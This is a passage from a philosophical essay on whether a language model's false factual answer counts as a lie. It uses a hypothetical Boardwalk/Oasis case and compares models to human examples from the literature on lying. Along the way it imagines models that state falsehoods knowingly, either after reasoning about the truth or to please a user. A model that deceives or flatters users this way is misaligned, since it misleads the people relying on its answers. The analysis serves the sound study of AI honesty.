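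The reply requires a change to Falkenberg's definition. The definition calls for an active belief at the time of the assertion, and Don's was weeks ago. An earlier active belief is also not enough to make an assertion a lie. Some people repeat a false story until they believe it, and when they tell it in good faith years later they are no longer lying, although the story began with a deliberate decision. To distinguish Don from them, we have to add that he still believes, at least dispositionally, that he wasn't at the office. This puts stored belief back into the definition, with the earlier active belief as an extra condition.

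Some people also lie without first considering the truth. Meibauer lists avoiding blame among the standard situations in which people lie. In his example, Barbie asks Ken whether he has eaten the chocolate, and he says that it wasn't him. Ken can say this before he has considered anything, and it would be strange to conclude that he therefore didn't lie.

A better defence is that the truth was active in Ken's mind without his noticing. He denied eating the chocolate because he had eaten it, so some part of the process that produced the denial must have registered that he had. On this view, a belief is active if it is affecting what the person thinks or does at the time, whether or not the person is aware of it. Whether Don's belief is active in this sense is a question for psychology.

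### Whether lying activates the truth

People are usually slower to lie than to tell the truth. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki et al., 2017) combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found a difference of about one standard deviation. A common explanation is that the truth comes to mind first and the liar has to overcome it. But as Aldert Vrij, whom Meibauer quotes, points out, liars also have to invent a plausible story, remember what they have told to whom, and avoid slips of the tongue.

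Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere (2014), in *Lying relies on the truth*, tested more directly whether people activate the truth when they lie. Participants answered questions truthfully or deceptively, and each question appeared with a distractor, either the true answer or the false one. Participants lied faster and made fewer errors when they saw the true answer. If they had produced lies without first activating the truth, the false answer should have helped them instead. In a second experiment the researchers showed the true answer more often, to encourage participants to use it, and the effect grew. *Lying relies on the truth* concludes that people can lie in two steps, first activating the truth and then building the lie from it.

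This supports the idea that the truth is active in a liar's mind during ordinary lies, but it is weaker evidence about Don. The easiest way for a participant to lie on demand about a simple question is to recall the truth and reverse it. Don already has his excuse ready, so he doesn't need to recall the truth to come up with it.

Experiments on practice come closer to his situation. In *Learning to lie* (2012), Van Bockstaele and colleagues had 42 people lie on half the trials and tell the truth on the rest. During a training phase, one group lied on 75% of trials, another on 25%, and a control group still on 50%. Lying became easier for people who did it more often and harder for people who did it less. When all three groups went back to 50%, the effect lasted only for the questions they had practised.

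Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A repeated lie becomes a truth?*, had 48 people give true and deceptive answers about themselves and others. They then told one group to speed up its deceptive answers, trained another group to do so, and gave a third no special treatment. The instruction made people lie faster, but only training removed the difference in speed between lying and telling the truth.

Practice can therefore make a lie as quick as the truth. The benefit was limited to the practised questions, which suggests that people may have learned particular false answers and begun to retrieve them directly, as Don would. But reaction times cannot rule out that the truth still became active and people got better at suppressing it. Even if a practised liar sometimes lies without actively thinking of the truth, he may need to think of it again as soon as Betty asks who was at the meeting.

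So the defence by unnoticed activation may work for Ken's denial, but it remains unproven for Don. If it fails for Don, supporters of the requirement have to rely on his earlier decision instead.

### Whether training gives a model an earlier moment

Nothing in a model's training obviously corresponds to that decision. While training fits its weights to text about Oasis, the model never needs to consider who first played at the club, recognise that it was Oasis, and decide to name someone else. The wrong answer is more likely a by-product of training on other text about Manchester bands.

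Models that researchers have trained to give false answers as a reflex are a harder case, because the true answer may well have been active in them early in training. But the training would have made the false answer more likely whatever the model was computing. If anyone decided that the model should say something false, it was the people who chose the training data.

A closer parallel to Don would be a model that, during training, writes in its reasoning that the band was Oasis, then names the Stone Roses because its instructions forbid crediting Oasis. Training rewards this answer, and after many repetitions the model gives it without any reasoning. The reply would then result from earlier occasions when the model had written out the truth and its false answer depended on that truth. It would still be an open question whether the later model, with different weights and no memory of those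 occasions, is responsible for them as Don is for his own decision. Nothing like this happened in the Boardwalk case, so the appeal to an earlier moment gives no reason to call that reply a lie.

### What "in mind" could mean for a model

If a model's occurrent beliefs are in its activations, as Chalmers suggests, the simplest test of whether it has the truth in mind is to look for the truth, in this case Oasis, in the activations behind its reply. But the truth can be present very weakly, and later layers may not use it. Few people would say that a man has something in mind just because a brain scan could in principle recover it.

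Representing a fact is also different from disbelieving a statement that contradicts it. Falkenberg's liar actively believes that her statement is false, but a model could represent Oasis in its middle layers and favour the Stone Roses in its later ones without representing the conflict. People infer that the statement is false so easily that they rarely notice the inference. Freitag mentions a speaker who knows enough to work out that her own prediction is false but fails to do so. He declines to base his argument on her because she may be irrational. Such failures could be common in a model.

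Conversely, a man who says he was at home last night can know that this is false without thinking about where he was. A model might represent "the Stone Roses" as wrong without having computed the right band. It would not have the truth about the Boardwalk in mind, but it might still meet Falkenberg's condition, which requires only an active belief that the statement is false.

A stricter test is whether the model could report the truth from what it has already computed. This is closer to how we treat people, since we usually find out what someone is thinking by asking. It excludes traces of Oasis that cannot affect anything the model writes. But asking a model is a poor way to apply the test, because the question may trigger recall, especially if it mentions Oasis. Barbie's remark about the book triggers Ken's recall in the same way, so his quick correction doesn't show that he was thinking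 of the payment before she spoke. Researchers would instead need to work out from the original activations what the model could have reported.

We also have to decide what "at the time" means. Falkenberg's t must be long enough for an assertion, so it makes more sense to include every forward pass that produces the statement than to choose only the pass that picks "Stone", where the reply starts to go wrong. A single pass yields only one token, and producing "Stone" is not yet an assertion.

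The relevant period may be too long if it includes the whole of a long answer. Suppose the model names the Stone Roses in its first sentence, computes the Oasis fact three paragraphs later, and does not correct itself. A person who remembers the truth just after speaking and keeps quiet may be deceiving her listener. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie on the traditional definition requires a statement, so her silence is not a lie. The relevant period should therefore end with the false statement.

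It is less clear when the period should begin. A model that reasons before it answers may write that Oasis opened at the Boardwalk and then tell the user that the Stone Roses did. The reasoning stays in its input, where every later pass can use it, though the passes that produce the answer may not. This is like a person who thought of the truth ten seconds ago and hasn't lost track of it. If we acquit the model because Oasis was absent from the final few passes, we take "at the time" more literally than we do with people.

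The readings give different results for different versions of the Boardwalk case:

| When does the model have the truth in mind? | Oasis never computed | Oasis computed in the middle layers, then lost | Oasis named in the reasoning, then contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is present in the pass that picks "Stone" | No | Yes, if lost on that pass | Only if that pass uses the reasoning |
| When it is present in any pass that produces the statement | No | Yes | Only if one of those passes uses the reasoning |
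| When the model can report it while producing the statement | No | Probably not | Yes, if it can still draw on the reasoning |
| When it is present at any time since the reasoning began | No | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means only that the truth was in mind. To lie, the model must also actively believe that its statement is false. This is doubtful where the model computed Oasis and then lost it, but much more plausible where it names Oasis in its reasoning and then uses that fact in choosing another band.

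In the Boardwalk case, the model never computed the Oasis fact and did no reasoning before it replied, so it did not have the truth in mind on any of these readings. On the active-belief view, its reply was an error, however firmly the weights encode the right answer. That would change only if something else in the computation amounted to an active belief that the Stone Roses were the wrong band, such as a retrieved memory that they played their first gig elsewhere.

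## The view that a stored belief is enough

Most definitions of lying mention belief without saying whether it must be active. In *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False*, Pepp quotes a typical definition by Don Fallis, in which the liar "believes that p is false", where p is what she says. Andreas Stokke's definition has the same clause.

Philosophers ordinarily count stored beliefs as beliefs, so a definition of lying that uses "believes" without qualification includes them. On this reading, a speaker meets the belief condition whenever she asserts something that contradicts a stored belief, whatever she is thinking at the time.

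David Hume, however, treated beliefs mainly as occurrences, and if "belief" is used in his sense, the same definitions of lying would require an active belief. A strict dispositionalist, by contrast, holds that believing something consists in having certain dispositions. On that view, a passing thought can express a belief but may not be the kind of thing that can be one, and Falkenberg's liar, who must actively believe that her statement is false, would be impossible.

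The usual definitions allow for stored belief but don't defend it. A defence of the dispositional reading comes from the theory of knowledge. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that the belief required for knowledge must be dispositional, because otherwise people would know far too little. A normal adult has known that 7 + 5 = 12 continuously since early childhood, but has actively believed it only occasionally.

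That argument doesn't transfer easily to lying. Knowing is a standing condition, so the belief it requires would naturally be one too. A lie happens at a particular moment and might require a particular thought at that moment. Rose and Schaffer also think "believe" has both senses in ordinary English, which would make the usual definitions of lying ambiguous.

### Why inattention is a poor excuse

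Suppose a man is selling a car that he once drove into a wall. A buyer asks whether it has ever been in an accident, and he says no while reading a message on his phone. He would have remembered the accident if he had thought about the question for a second. It would be strange to say that he stopped believing in the accident while he read the message, so he said something he believed to be false.

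If lying required an active belief, people could also avoid counting as liars by managing their attention. A second seller with the same history might teach himself to think hard about the new tyres whenever a buyer asks about accidents, so that he says no while thinking only about them. Few buyers would agree that he hadn't lied.

But the second seller uses the trick of thinking about the tyres only because he believes that the car hit a wall. The first seller's belief plays no part in his answer. He was careless with someone who was relying on him, and the buyer can blame him for that without calling him a liar. So a duty to attend to what one knows makes both men blameworthy, but only the second is clearly lying. Anyone who thinks a contrary stored belief is enough for lying has to say that the first seller is lying too, along with Ken, who briefly forgot a payment.

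The model in the Boardwalk case is at best like the first seller. Nothing suggests that it named the Stone Roses because it had stored the fact about Oasis. It is also unclear whether a second's thought would have helped.

### The British professor

In *The trouble with being sincere*, Kahane and Chan (2011) dispute the view that an insincere assertion is simply one the speaker does not believe. They adapted a case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. He described a British professor who believes deep down that British degrees are better than foreign ones. Her hiring decisions and letters of recommendation make this belief plain, but she isn't aware of it. When she considers the evidence, she judges that undergraduate degrees from other countries are just as good.

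Pepp retells it as a problem for definitions of lying. A newspaper asks the professor to compare British and American universities. She wants to fend off cuts to university funding, so she says British universities are the best in the world.

She seems to be lying, yet her statement agrees with what she believes deep down, so she would count as truthful if stored belief decided the matter. There may be no clear answer about what she believes, since she behaves one way and has judged another. Even then, the belief condition is inadequate, because it still seems clear that she is being untruthful.

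One reply is that we should give up our intuition about the professor. A referee suggested to Pepp that someone might be more certain of the belief condition than of any judgment about this example. If it is unclear whether the professor believes what she says, such a person will conclude that it is equally unclear whether she is lying.

Pepp answers with a case in which the intuition is harder to give up. On the bus to work, Sue sees the back of a man with a bag of beach gear and thinks he is skipping work to go to the beach. Later her boss, who is at home sick, calls to ask how things are going. Sue wants to make trouble for her rival Tom, so she says he has skipped work to go to the beach, though she saw him in his office minutes earlier. In fact the man on the bus was Tom, who was bringing the gear in to return it to a colleague. In a sense Sue believes what she told her boss, because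 she believes it of the man on the bus, and that man is Tom. But this does not weaken the impression that she lied.

The objector can reply that Sue is plainly lying because she also plainly believes that Tom is at work. Pepp allows this, but points out that the objector then needs an account of what Sue said that depends on how she thinks of Tom, as well as on which man she was talking about. Many philosophers would willingly accept that. Sue's case does show that a judgment that someone is lying can be right even when it is puzzling what she believes. It is less clear that the case helps with the professor, because her behaviour conflicts with what she judges, whereas Sue has only failed to recognise someone.

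Another way to save the belief condition is to say that the professor has two beliefs. She judged that foreign degrees are equally good, and perhaps that is enough for her to believe that her statement is false, even if she also believes that it is true. Pepp replies in a footnote by imagining that the professor had instead told the newspaper that degrees from different countries are equally good. She concluded this from the evidence, but it contradicts her deep belief. If any contrary belief makes a speaker untruthful, she would have been untruthful in reporting her own conclusion, which seems wrong.

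The footnote is more relevant to the Boardwalk case than the original example is. The original example suggests that people can lie without a contrary stored belief, which has little bearing on a model that has one. The professor in the footnote contradicts a stored belief and doesn't seem to be lying.

A defender could point out that her deep belief is a prejudice, which she might disown if she noticed it, whereas Ken is glad to be reminded of his payment. But that only shows that Ken would correct himself, which doesn't make him look more like a liar than she does.

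### When stored information is a belief

All this assumes that the model believes the Oasis fact. On the representational view of belief, storing a representation is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the representation must also be "apt to be deployed" in the ways characteristic of belief, such as in relevant inferences. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that stores a sentence in machine language meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. The robot can act as a human believer would because, when someone asks which elements make up water, it finds the sentence and uses it to answer. If it answered "helium and carbon", it would still have the sentence stored but would not be ready to use it.

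People also retain information that falls short of belief. Someone who memorises word pairs, such as "bird" and "truck", may not consciously remember most of them two weeks later but still find them easier to learn the second time. She has retained something, but it would be odd to say that she still believes "truck" went with "bird", or that she is lying if she gives a different word.

Chalmers argues that to understand AI systems, researchers have to identify their attitudes as well as the propositions they represent, since a system might suppose or desire something without believing it. Dispositional attitudes, in his rough description, are "typically inactive but can be activated". The Oasis fact seems to fit, because a prompt that starts with the band's name activates it. But the description doesn't specify how easy it must be to activate an attitude, or what may activate it.

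In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. Someone with a dispositional belief has already formed it and only has to retrieve it from memory, while someone with a disposition to believe has yet to form the belief but would if the question came up. For example, most people have never considered whether a piano weighs more than a sandwich. On Audi's account, they don't yet believe that it does, though they would as soon as they considered it.

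Calderon and colleagues' profiles divide models' answers in roughly the same way. A model that reaches a fact by thinking has probably retrieved it if the fact was encoded, and probably worked it out if it was not. In the second case, the model probably had at most a disposition to believe the fact. Contradicting that fact would not be a lie even if stored belief is enough, because the model had no belief to contradict. Audi's distinction is less helpful for facts that are in memory but hard to reach.

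Philosophers have argued about such facts since the 1960s, in a debate about whether knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, who answers questions about English history correctly but feels that he is guessing. Radford claimed that Jean knows the answers without believing them. In the version that Rose and Schaffer discuss, Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a test. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She correctly writes "1603" but feels that she is guessing.

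Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate believes it all along, though only dispositionally. She has the date in memory, and the memory seems to have guided what she wrote. Her panic merely masks her disposition to recall it, just as careful packaging can keep a glass from shattering even though the glass is still fragile.

Ordinary speakers are more willing to say that Kate knows the date than that she believes it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, surveyed people about five cases of this kind. In Kate's case, 87% said she knew the date, but only 37% said she believed it. Different people had answered the two questions, so Rose and Schaffer put both to the same 35 people, and 18 said she knew it and did not believe it. When Rose and Schaffer revised the survey to bring out the dispositional sense of "believe", the result reversed.

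The revised survey is good evidence that people recognise a sense in which Kate believes the date, but it doesn't establish that this is the sense that matters for lying. Viebahn reports that most writers on lying want a definition that respects ordinary speakers' intuitions. About half of the speakers surveyed were unwilling to say that Kate believed something she knew but couldn't recall.

The case for Kate is also stronger than the case for the model. Her memory led her to the right answer, while the model's stored fact had no such effect on its reply. Her panic is temporary and comes from outside her memory. The model's difficulty with the Boardwalk question may come from the way training stored the fact, under the band's name rather than the club's. If so, the model never had a disposition to answer correctly that something could mask.

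Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *In Between* (2001) that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* applies the idea to people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. Forgetting can produce the same state. When a person gradually forgets a former neighbour's name over the years, there may be no moment at which she stops believing that this was his name.

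Rose and Schaffer also describe how Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel distinguish knowledge from belief. Knowledge requires a clear capacity to access the information, while belief requires a clear tendency to use it consistently. By that standard, a model that can state the Oasis fact in one form and gets it wrong in another may know it without clearly believing it. Its wrong answer would then fall outside a definition of lying based only on what the speaker believes, but Augustine's wording, "knows or thinks", would still cover it.

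According to *AI Wellbeing*, Schwitzgebel's own theory also implies that an artificial system would need conscious experience to be a clear case of a believer. A model without experience could then be at most a borderline believer, however easily it recalled its facts. Few other theories of belief require this.

### Three models that give the same answer

Suppose three models each tell a user that the Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, though each has encoded the fact that Oasis played theirs there. The first model answers correctly if it can think before answering. The second still gets it wrong after thinking, but picks Oasis from a list of four bands. The third fails both ways and produces the fact only when it continues the Wikipedia passage where it probably encountered the fact.

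The first model is the most like Kate. Having to answer at once is a temporary obstacle, like her panic, and without it the model retrieves the fact with no hint. One can reasonably argue that it believes Oasis came first, and therefore that it said something it believes to be false.

A separate question is how reliably the model would have to reach the fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* counts a failure as recoverable by thinking if at least one of 16 attempts with thinking succeeds, so the label covers models that find the fact nearly every time as well as those that find it once. The paper compares thinking with a hint that gives the model the first token of the right answer. For answers of two or more tokens, the hint corrected about 60% of the failures that thinking could recover and 27–34% of the rest.

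Thinking and the hint tend to help with the same facts, but not always. Of the failures that the hint corrected, thinking had not recovered 23% in a model with 8 billion parameters and 38% in one with 70 billion. In these cases, the model had failed to find the answer in 16 attempts but found it when given the first token. Some of these corrections may be better guesses, since a first token rules out most wrong answers. Still, it is hard to see how much help a model would have to need in retrieving a stored fact before that fact stopped being a belief.

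The second model has a disposition that dispositionalists often cite, the disposition to assent to a statement when someone presents it. It lacks the readiness that the representational view requires, because it can't call up the fact when a question depends on it. Human recognition doesn't settle whether the disposition or the readiness matters more. A witness might tell the police that a burglar had a beard, and an hour later correctly pick a clean-shaven man out of a line-up without hesitation. She must have had some memory of his face, but it doesn't follow that she believed he was clean-shaven when she said he had a beard.

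It is also unclear whether the model retrieves the stored fact when it reads "Oasis" in the list or chooses Oasis because the other three bands seem less likely. In the second case, it would have had at most a disposition to believe the fact.

The third model is more like a small child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor" without understanding it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks that at some point on the way to full understanding, it is best to say that the child half believes it. The third model has barely started on that path and may have stored little more than a sequence of words, even though Calderon and colleagues would count the fact as encoded. Nobody would call a glass fragile if it broke only when one particular hammer hit it in one particular spot, and it is similarly implausible that the model believes the fact and that every prompt but one masks the belief.

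Whether each model believes the Oasis fact depends on how much access belief requires:

| What belief requires | Recalls the fact after thinking | Only picks it from a list | Only continues the original passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some prompt can activate the fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model accepts the fact when someone suggests it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model can find the fact without a hint, given time | Yes | No | No |
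| The model finds the fact at once whenever a question needs it | No | No | No |

All three models gave the user the same words. If a contrary stored belief is enough, a "yes" means the Boardwalk reply meets the belief condition, and a "no" means the reply was an error.

The most lenient standard, which counts any encoded fact as a belief, is hard to accept. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors in their test to failures to recall encoded facts, and a larger share in stronger models. Under this standard, those errors contradict the model's beliefs. The belief condition is supposed to separate lies from mistakes, but it would group most of a strong model's factual mistakes with lies.

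The strictest standard avoids this, but under it a model that fails to retrieve a fact when asked for it doesn't believe that fact. The verdict on the Boardwalk case would then be the same as if lying required an active belief. The standard is also too strict for people, since Harry still thinks plaid ties are hideous even if he needs a moment to remember it.

The third standard fits best with the argument about inattention. The first seller is at fault because he would have remembered the accident if he had thought for a second. Only the first model could do anything comparable, and the comparison is imperfect because a developer or user often decides whether a model thinks before it answers.

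The view that a stored belief is enough for lying is therefore most plausible for the first model. But that model may resemble the professor who tells the newspaper what she has concluded. If the computation behind its reply amounts to a judgment that the Stone Roses played there first, the model said what it judged to be true while contradicting a stored belief, and Pepp's footnote suggests that this is not lying.

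## Views that look to judgement, dissent or intention instead

Whether a liar's belief must be active matters only if lying requires her to believe that her statement is false. Some philosophers think it is enough that she doesn't believe it is true. Others replace belief with what she would think if she considered the statement, what she judges, or her reasons for speaking.

### Saying what one doesn't believe

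Suppose a surveyor who never went down to the cellar tells a buyer that it is dry. He has no opinion about the cellar, so he doesn't believe his statement is false. According to Pepp, Roy Sorensen shares Thomas Carson's view that people can lie by saying things they are unsure of. Seana Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise counts "agnostics" as liars if they assert something without qualification.

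This is appealing because the surveyor misleads the buyer about himself. Simpson (1992) argues in *Lying, Liars and Language* that a liar falsely presents himself as believing something and insincerely invites the listener to trust him about it. The surveyor does both, just as he would if he had seen the damp.

The definition also covers an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in which a man begs for money by saying that all his children need medical attention. He has no children, and he thinks that a statement about children who don't exist is neither true nor false. He isn't lying under the traditional definition, because he doesn't believe that the statement is false. On Carson's view he can be lying, because he doesn't believe that it is true.

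Jennifer Saul, however, thinks that someone who says things she is unsure of is bullshitting rather than lying, and Pepp is also inclined to think that lying takes more than a missing belief. The surveyor has no idea what is true, so he isn't steering the buyer away from anything he himself believes. Some people also seem to lie while believing what they say, such as the British professor and, as Freitag notes, the Prophet in Freitag's own example. So it is doubtful that a missing belief is either enough for lying or required for it.

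To apply the definition to the Boardwalk reply, we need to know whether the model believed its answer. Suppose researchers ask two models the question eight times each, in separate conversations. One names the Stone Roses every time, and also answers "the Boardwalk" when asked where the Stone Roses started. The other names the Stone Roses once and then several other bands. The first model plausibly believes its false answer, so it is wrong but not lying. The second seems to have no belief either way, and if it states its guesses as facts, this definition counts them as lies. (Carson also requires a lie to be false, so he would excuse the model whenever it happened to name Oasis.)

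On this view, whether the model stored the fact makes no difference to how we should judge its guess, just as it makes no difference whether the journalist forgot the fact or never knew it. This may fairly describe what is wrong with confident guessing, but it no longer distinguishes contradicting what one knows from making something up.

The comparison with the surveyor may also be too harsh on the model, because the surveyor knows that he hasn't looked. Donald Davidson, whom Simpson quotes, thought that a liar must intend both to represent himself as believing what he does not and to hide that intention. If nothing in a model's computation marks its answer as a guess, it is hard to see how the model could intend to pass the guess off as a belief.

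### Dissenting from what one says

The professor's case suggests that a speaker's conscious judgement of her statement matters more than what she believes deep down. Pepp develops this idea into the Dissent Analysis, on which a speaker is untruthful if and only if she says something to someone and is disposed to dissent from it mentally. A speaker mentally dissents from a claim when she considers whether it is true and rejects it in her own thinking.

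A speaker can be untruthful without dissenting while she is talking. The car seller who said no while reading his phone would have thought "it hit a wall" if he had considered the question, so he was untruthful. Ken is harder to classify, because he did consider how much money he had, and he rejects his answer only when Barbie mentions the book.

A model can be in a similar position. Suppose it answers "the Stone Roses" when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. When the user then asks whether the Stone Roses really started there, it says no, that was Oasis. If it does this reliably, it has a disposition to reject its own statement. The dispositional version of the analysis could then count the original reply as untruthful, even though the model hadn't retrieved the Oasis fact at the time.

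One would first have to check that the model doesn't withdraw every answer a user questions. If it also abandons "Oasis" when asked whether it is sure, it is disposed to give way rather than to dissent. The second question also mentions the Stone Roses, which may lead the model to retrieve where they actually started. The model would still be rejecting its own statement, but not because of the stored fact about Oasis.

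Pepp herself doesn't accept the Dissent Analysis, because a speaker can be clearly untruthful when it is unclear whether she is disposed to dissent. In a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Peter has heard of a politician and a musician, both called Paderewski, and doesn't realise they are the same man. He thinks the musician has musical talent and the politician has none. Suppose he tells John that Paderewski is musically talented, meaning to deceive him about the politician. Peter is being untruthful, but he would accept that sentence when thinking of the musician and reject it when thinking of the politician.

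Requiring that Peter actually dissent as he speaks doesn't help. He might sincerely praise the musician while thinking how funny it is that a politician of the same name has no talent. He would be truthful even though he was mentally rejecting the sentence he was saying.

One could instead ask whether the speaker is disposed to dissent from the claim under the guise, or way of thinking of it, that he has when he makes it. Pepp argues that a guise would have to include nearly everything Peter thinks about the man, since Peter might come to believe that both Paderewskis are politicians and differ only in talent. But the idea is useful for the Boardwalk case, where the model accepts its answer when it starts from the club and rejects it when it starts from the band. If only the way the model approached the claim at the time counts, the reply wasn't untruthful, even though the model later rejects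 it.

Andreas Stokke holds a related view, that a speaker is insincere if she does not mentally assent to what she says. Pepp thinks this makes sense for insincerity, which includes bullshitting, but that lying requires something stronger. Stokke's view is also hard to apply to a model. If nothing a model computes counts as assent, all its statements are insincere, including "Oasis" when it retrieves the fact correctly. If settling firmly on an answer counts as assent, the model that names the Stone Roses every time is sincere and the one that guesses is not.

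### Judging false what one believes

Krstic (2025), in *Lying by Asserting What You Believe is True*, argues that people can lie by asserting something they confidently and consciously believe, if they also judge it false. His main example is what he calls transparent delusion. A patient might believe that he is Hitler and say so, while also judging that he can't be, since Hitler is dead and he is not. Krstic's earlier *Transparent Delusion* (2020) describes patients who judge such thoughts false and therefore try to abandon them, but fail.

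Krstic explains how this can happen by dividing the evaluation of a thought into two steps. People first strip the thought of personal associations, such as its emotional importance, and then test it against what they know about the world. If the first step fails, the associations interfere with the test. Some parents, for example, cannot believe that their child takes drugs even while looking at the child's bong. If the second step fails, the person never brings the thought together with the contrary judgement in a way that would make him revise it.

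Suppose one of those parents, a father, also judges from the evidence that his daughter does take drugs. He tells her headteacher that she has never taken any, so that the school won't expel her. If he is in the state Krstic describes, he believes what he said, but he still seems to be lying.

The example depends on the father believing that his daughter is innocent. He may only wish that she were, or be unable to stop picturing her that way. If so, he is telling an ordinary lie, and the usual belief condition covers it.

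Philosophers also disagree about whether conscious judgement is decisive for sincerity. Unnsteinsson argues in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* that a speaker's implicit or unconscious states can determine what she expresses, and therefore what it takes for her to be sincere. This argument does not make the stored Oasis fact relevant to the model's sincerity, because it concerns states that determine what the speaker expresses, and the Oasis fact played no part in determining what the model expressed by "the Stone Roses did".

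The Boardwalk reply resembles a failure of the second step, because the model never retrieved the stored fact that could have corrected its answer. But Krstic's patient has already judged that his belief is false, while the model never judged that the Stone Roses were the wrong band. So on Krstic's view the model didn't lie, whether or not the Oasis fact counts as one of its beliefs. A model that wrote in its reasoning that the Stone Roses were the wrong answer, and then gave the user that answer as fact, would be lying whatever we said about the beliefs in its weights.

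### The anxious host

All these definitions pair a statement with the speaker's state of mind about it, but none requires that state of mind to be connected to why she spoke. Pepp thinks untruthfulness involves a tight connection between what a speaker says and the thinking that motivates and sustains her saying it. She reports that Kahane and Chan also look to a speaker's motives, rather than to any one attitude the speaker has towards what she says.

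In her main example, a nervous man gives a dinner party. He hardly knows one of his guests, Isaac, and thinks of him mainly as a vegetarian, so he has made sure there is enough vegetarian food. Then he notices that the other guests keep failing to pass Isaac the steak, and because he wants everyone to feel welcome, he says, "Isaac might like some meat."

The host isn't lying, although he is thinking of Isaac as a vegetarian at that moment. He is too flustered to connect the two thoughts. Pepp also considers a stronger version, in which the host is reminding himself that Isaac doesn't want meat while he offers it. She thinks that even then he is neither lying nor untruthful.

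One could reply that the host is untruthful but not lying, because lying has further conditions and he doesn't meet one of them. Pepp concedes that this weakens the example. But those conditions are mostly meant to exclude jokes and irony, and the host is speaking seriously.

She therefore adds a reverse case. The host is confused in the same way, but this time he notices that another guest is uneasy about Isaac's empty plate. To calm her, he whispers that it's okay, Isaac doesn't want any. This seems to be a white lie, because he is worried that Isaac has missed out and says the opposite. Yet he is thinking of Isaac as a vegetarian, and he would accept what he said as a claim about a vegetarian.

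The first host also matters for the view that a liar must have the truth in mind. In the milder version, a supporter of Falkenberg's definition can say that the host has an active belief about Isaac but hasn't noticed that it makes his statement false. That reply fails in the stronger version, where he is thinking the exact opposite of what he says. Some readers may doubt that anyone could do this, but if it is possible, an active belief that one's statement is false is not enough for lying, because the belief may play no part in producing the statement.

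It is easier to imagine in a model, where one part of a layer's computation could represent that the Stone Roses are the wrong band while another part favours them, without either affecting the other. The model would have the truth "in mind" on most readings of the phrase, but it would be no more of a liar than the host.

### The truth serum and the liar serum

Perhaps untruthfulness depends on the speaker's belief about her own act of speaking, so that she is untruthful if she believes that the statement she is making is false. The host has no such belief, because he isn't thinking about his statement. Pepp tests this proposal with two hypothetical cases involving drugs.

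Interrogators are questioning a jewel thief who wrongly believes they have given her a truth serum. She thinks the serum works by making it seem to her that she is saying something false when she is telling the truth. She also thinks it sometimes fails, so she tries to name a false location for the jewels. The location she names is false, but she believes she has probably told them where the jewels are. She has lied, although she didn't believe her statement was false.

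In the other story, a witness to the robbery wrongly believes that the thieves have injected her with a liar serum, which makes her statements seem true to her when they are false. She tries to be honest anyway and tells the police that six people were in the getaway car. She believes this statement is false, but she isn't lying.

An operator could easily create a similar case for a model by telling it, falsely, that a fault turns its answers into their opposites. If the model tried to answer correctly and wrote "Oasis", it might represent its own reply as false, but it would be no more dishonest than the witness.

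The thief intends to say something false and the witness doesn't, so it is natural to define untruthfulness by that intention. This definition fits people who aim to avoid the truth, such as a man questioned by guards about a friend who has escaped from prison. It also fits some speakers who don't wish to deceive. In Krstic's *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, Pinocchio is hiding a murderer, who can hear him talking to the police. He tells them that the man isn't there, and he chooses this sentence because it is false. He knows that his nose will grow and that the police will then realize the man is there.

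Most liars, however, don't care whether what they say is false. In another of Pepp's examples, a man joins a conversation in which everyone is boasting and says that he got a PhD at ten. He knows that he didn't, but he would be delighted if he had. Pepp compares such speakers to the philosopher Michael Bratman's marathon runner, who knows that the race will wear down her shoes but isn't trying to wear them down, and wouldn't rub them with a pumice stone to wear them down further.

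Bratman thinks that the runner may still wear down her shoes intentionally, especially if she notices the wear and the shoes are a family heirloom. So perhaps the boaster intentionally says something false without aiming to. But intentionally saying something false can't be what makes people untruthful in general. Pablo Ibbieta was untruthful even though he accidentally told the guards the truth, and nobody can intentionally say something false by saying something true. If the definition instead requires that the speaker intentionally say something she believes to be false, the serum cases are a problem again.

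Pepp finally considers a weaker claim, that an untruthful speaker must either intend her statement to be false or believe that it is. Even this may fail. An employee who has spent an hour surfing the internet might tell her boss that she was working on a report. If she only wants to look busy, and thinks that someone has given her truth serum, she neither intends to say something false nor expects to. Pepp isn't certain about this case, because the employee may then conclude that she was working on the report. But Pepp suspects that some part of acting intentionally, other than the act, the aim or the belief, makes a statement untruthful, and that identifying it is a task for the philosophy of action.

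### What the link could be in a model

We can use the host's case to judge the Boardwalk reply even without a full definition. The model didn't lie, because it had no contrary thought that could have helped produce its answer. It also didn't lie in the version where it computes Oasis in the middle layers and then loses it, since the later layers would have favoured the Stone Roses anyway.

It is harder to say what kind of link between the stored fact and the reply would make the reply a lie. It is not enough that the reply would have changed if the stored fact had been different. Suppose the model retrieves Oasis, this activates its information about other Manchester bands, and the Stone Roses come out as the most probable answer. The reply depends on the true answer, but the model has only confused two bands.

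The test can also miss real lies. The boaster would have claimed a PhD at ten whether or not he had one, so his statement doesn't depend on the truth. It seems to be a lie because he recognised it was false and said it anyway. The host, by contrast, never took Isaac's diet into account when deciding what to say.

Suppose a user says that he loves the Stone Roses and would be happy to learn that they started at the Boardwalk. A model could resemble the boaster if it retrieved the Oasis fact but named the Stone Roses to please him, and would have done so whichever band it had retrieved. Changing the stored fact would then not change the reply. To tell whether the model lied, researchers would have to find out whether it represented the answer as false when it settled on it, and whether that counted against giving the answer.

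## What an activation-based lie detector reads

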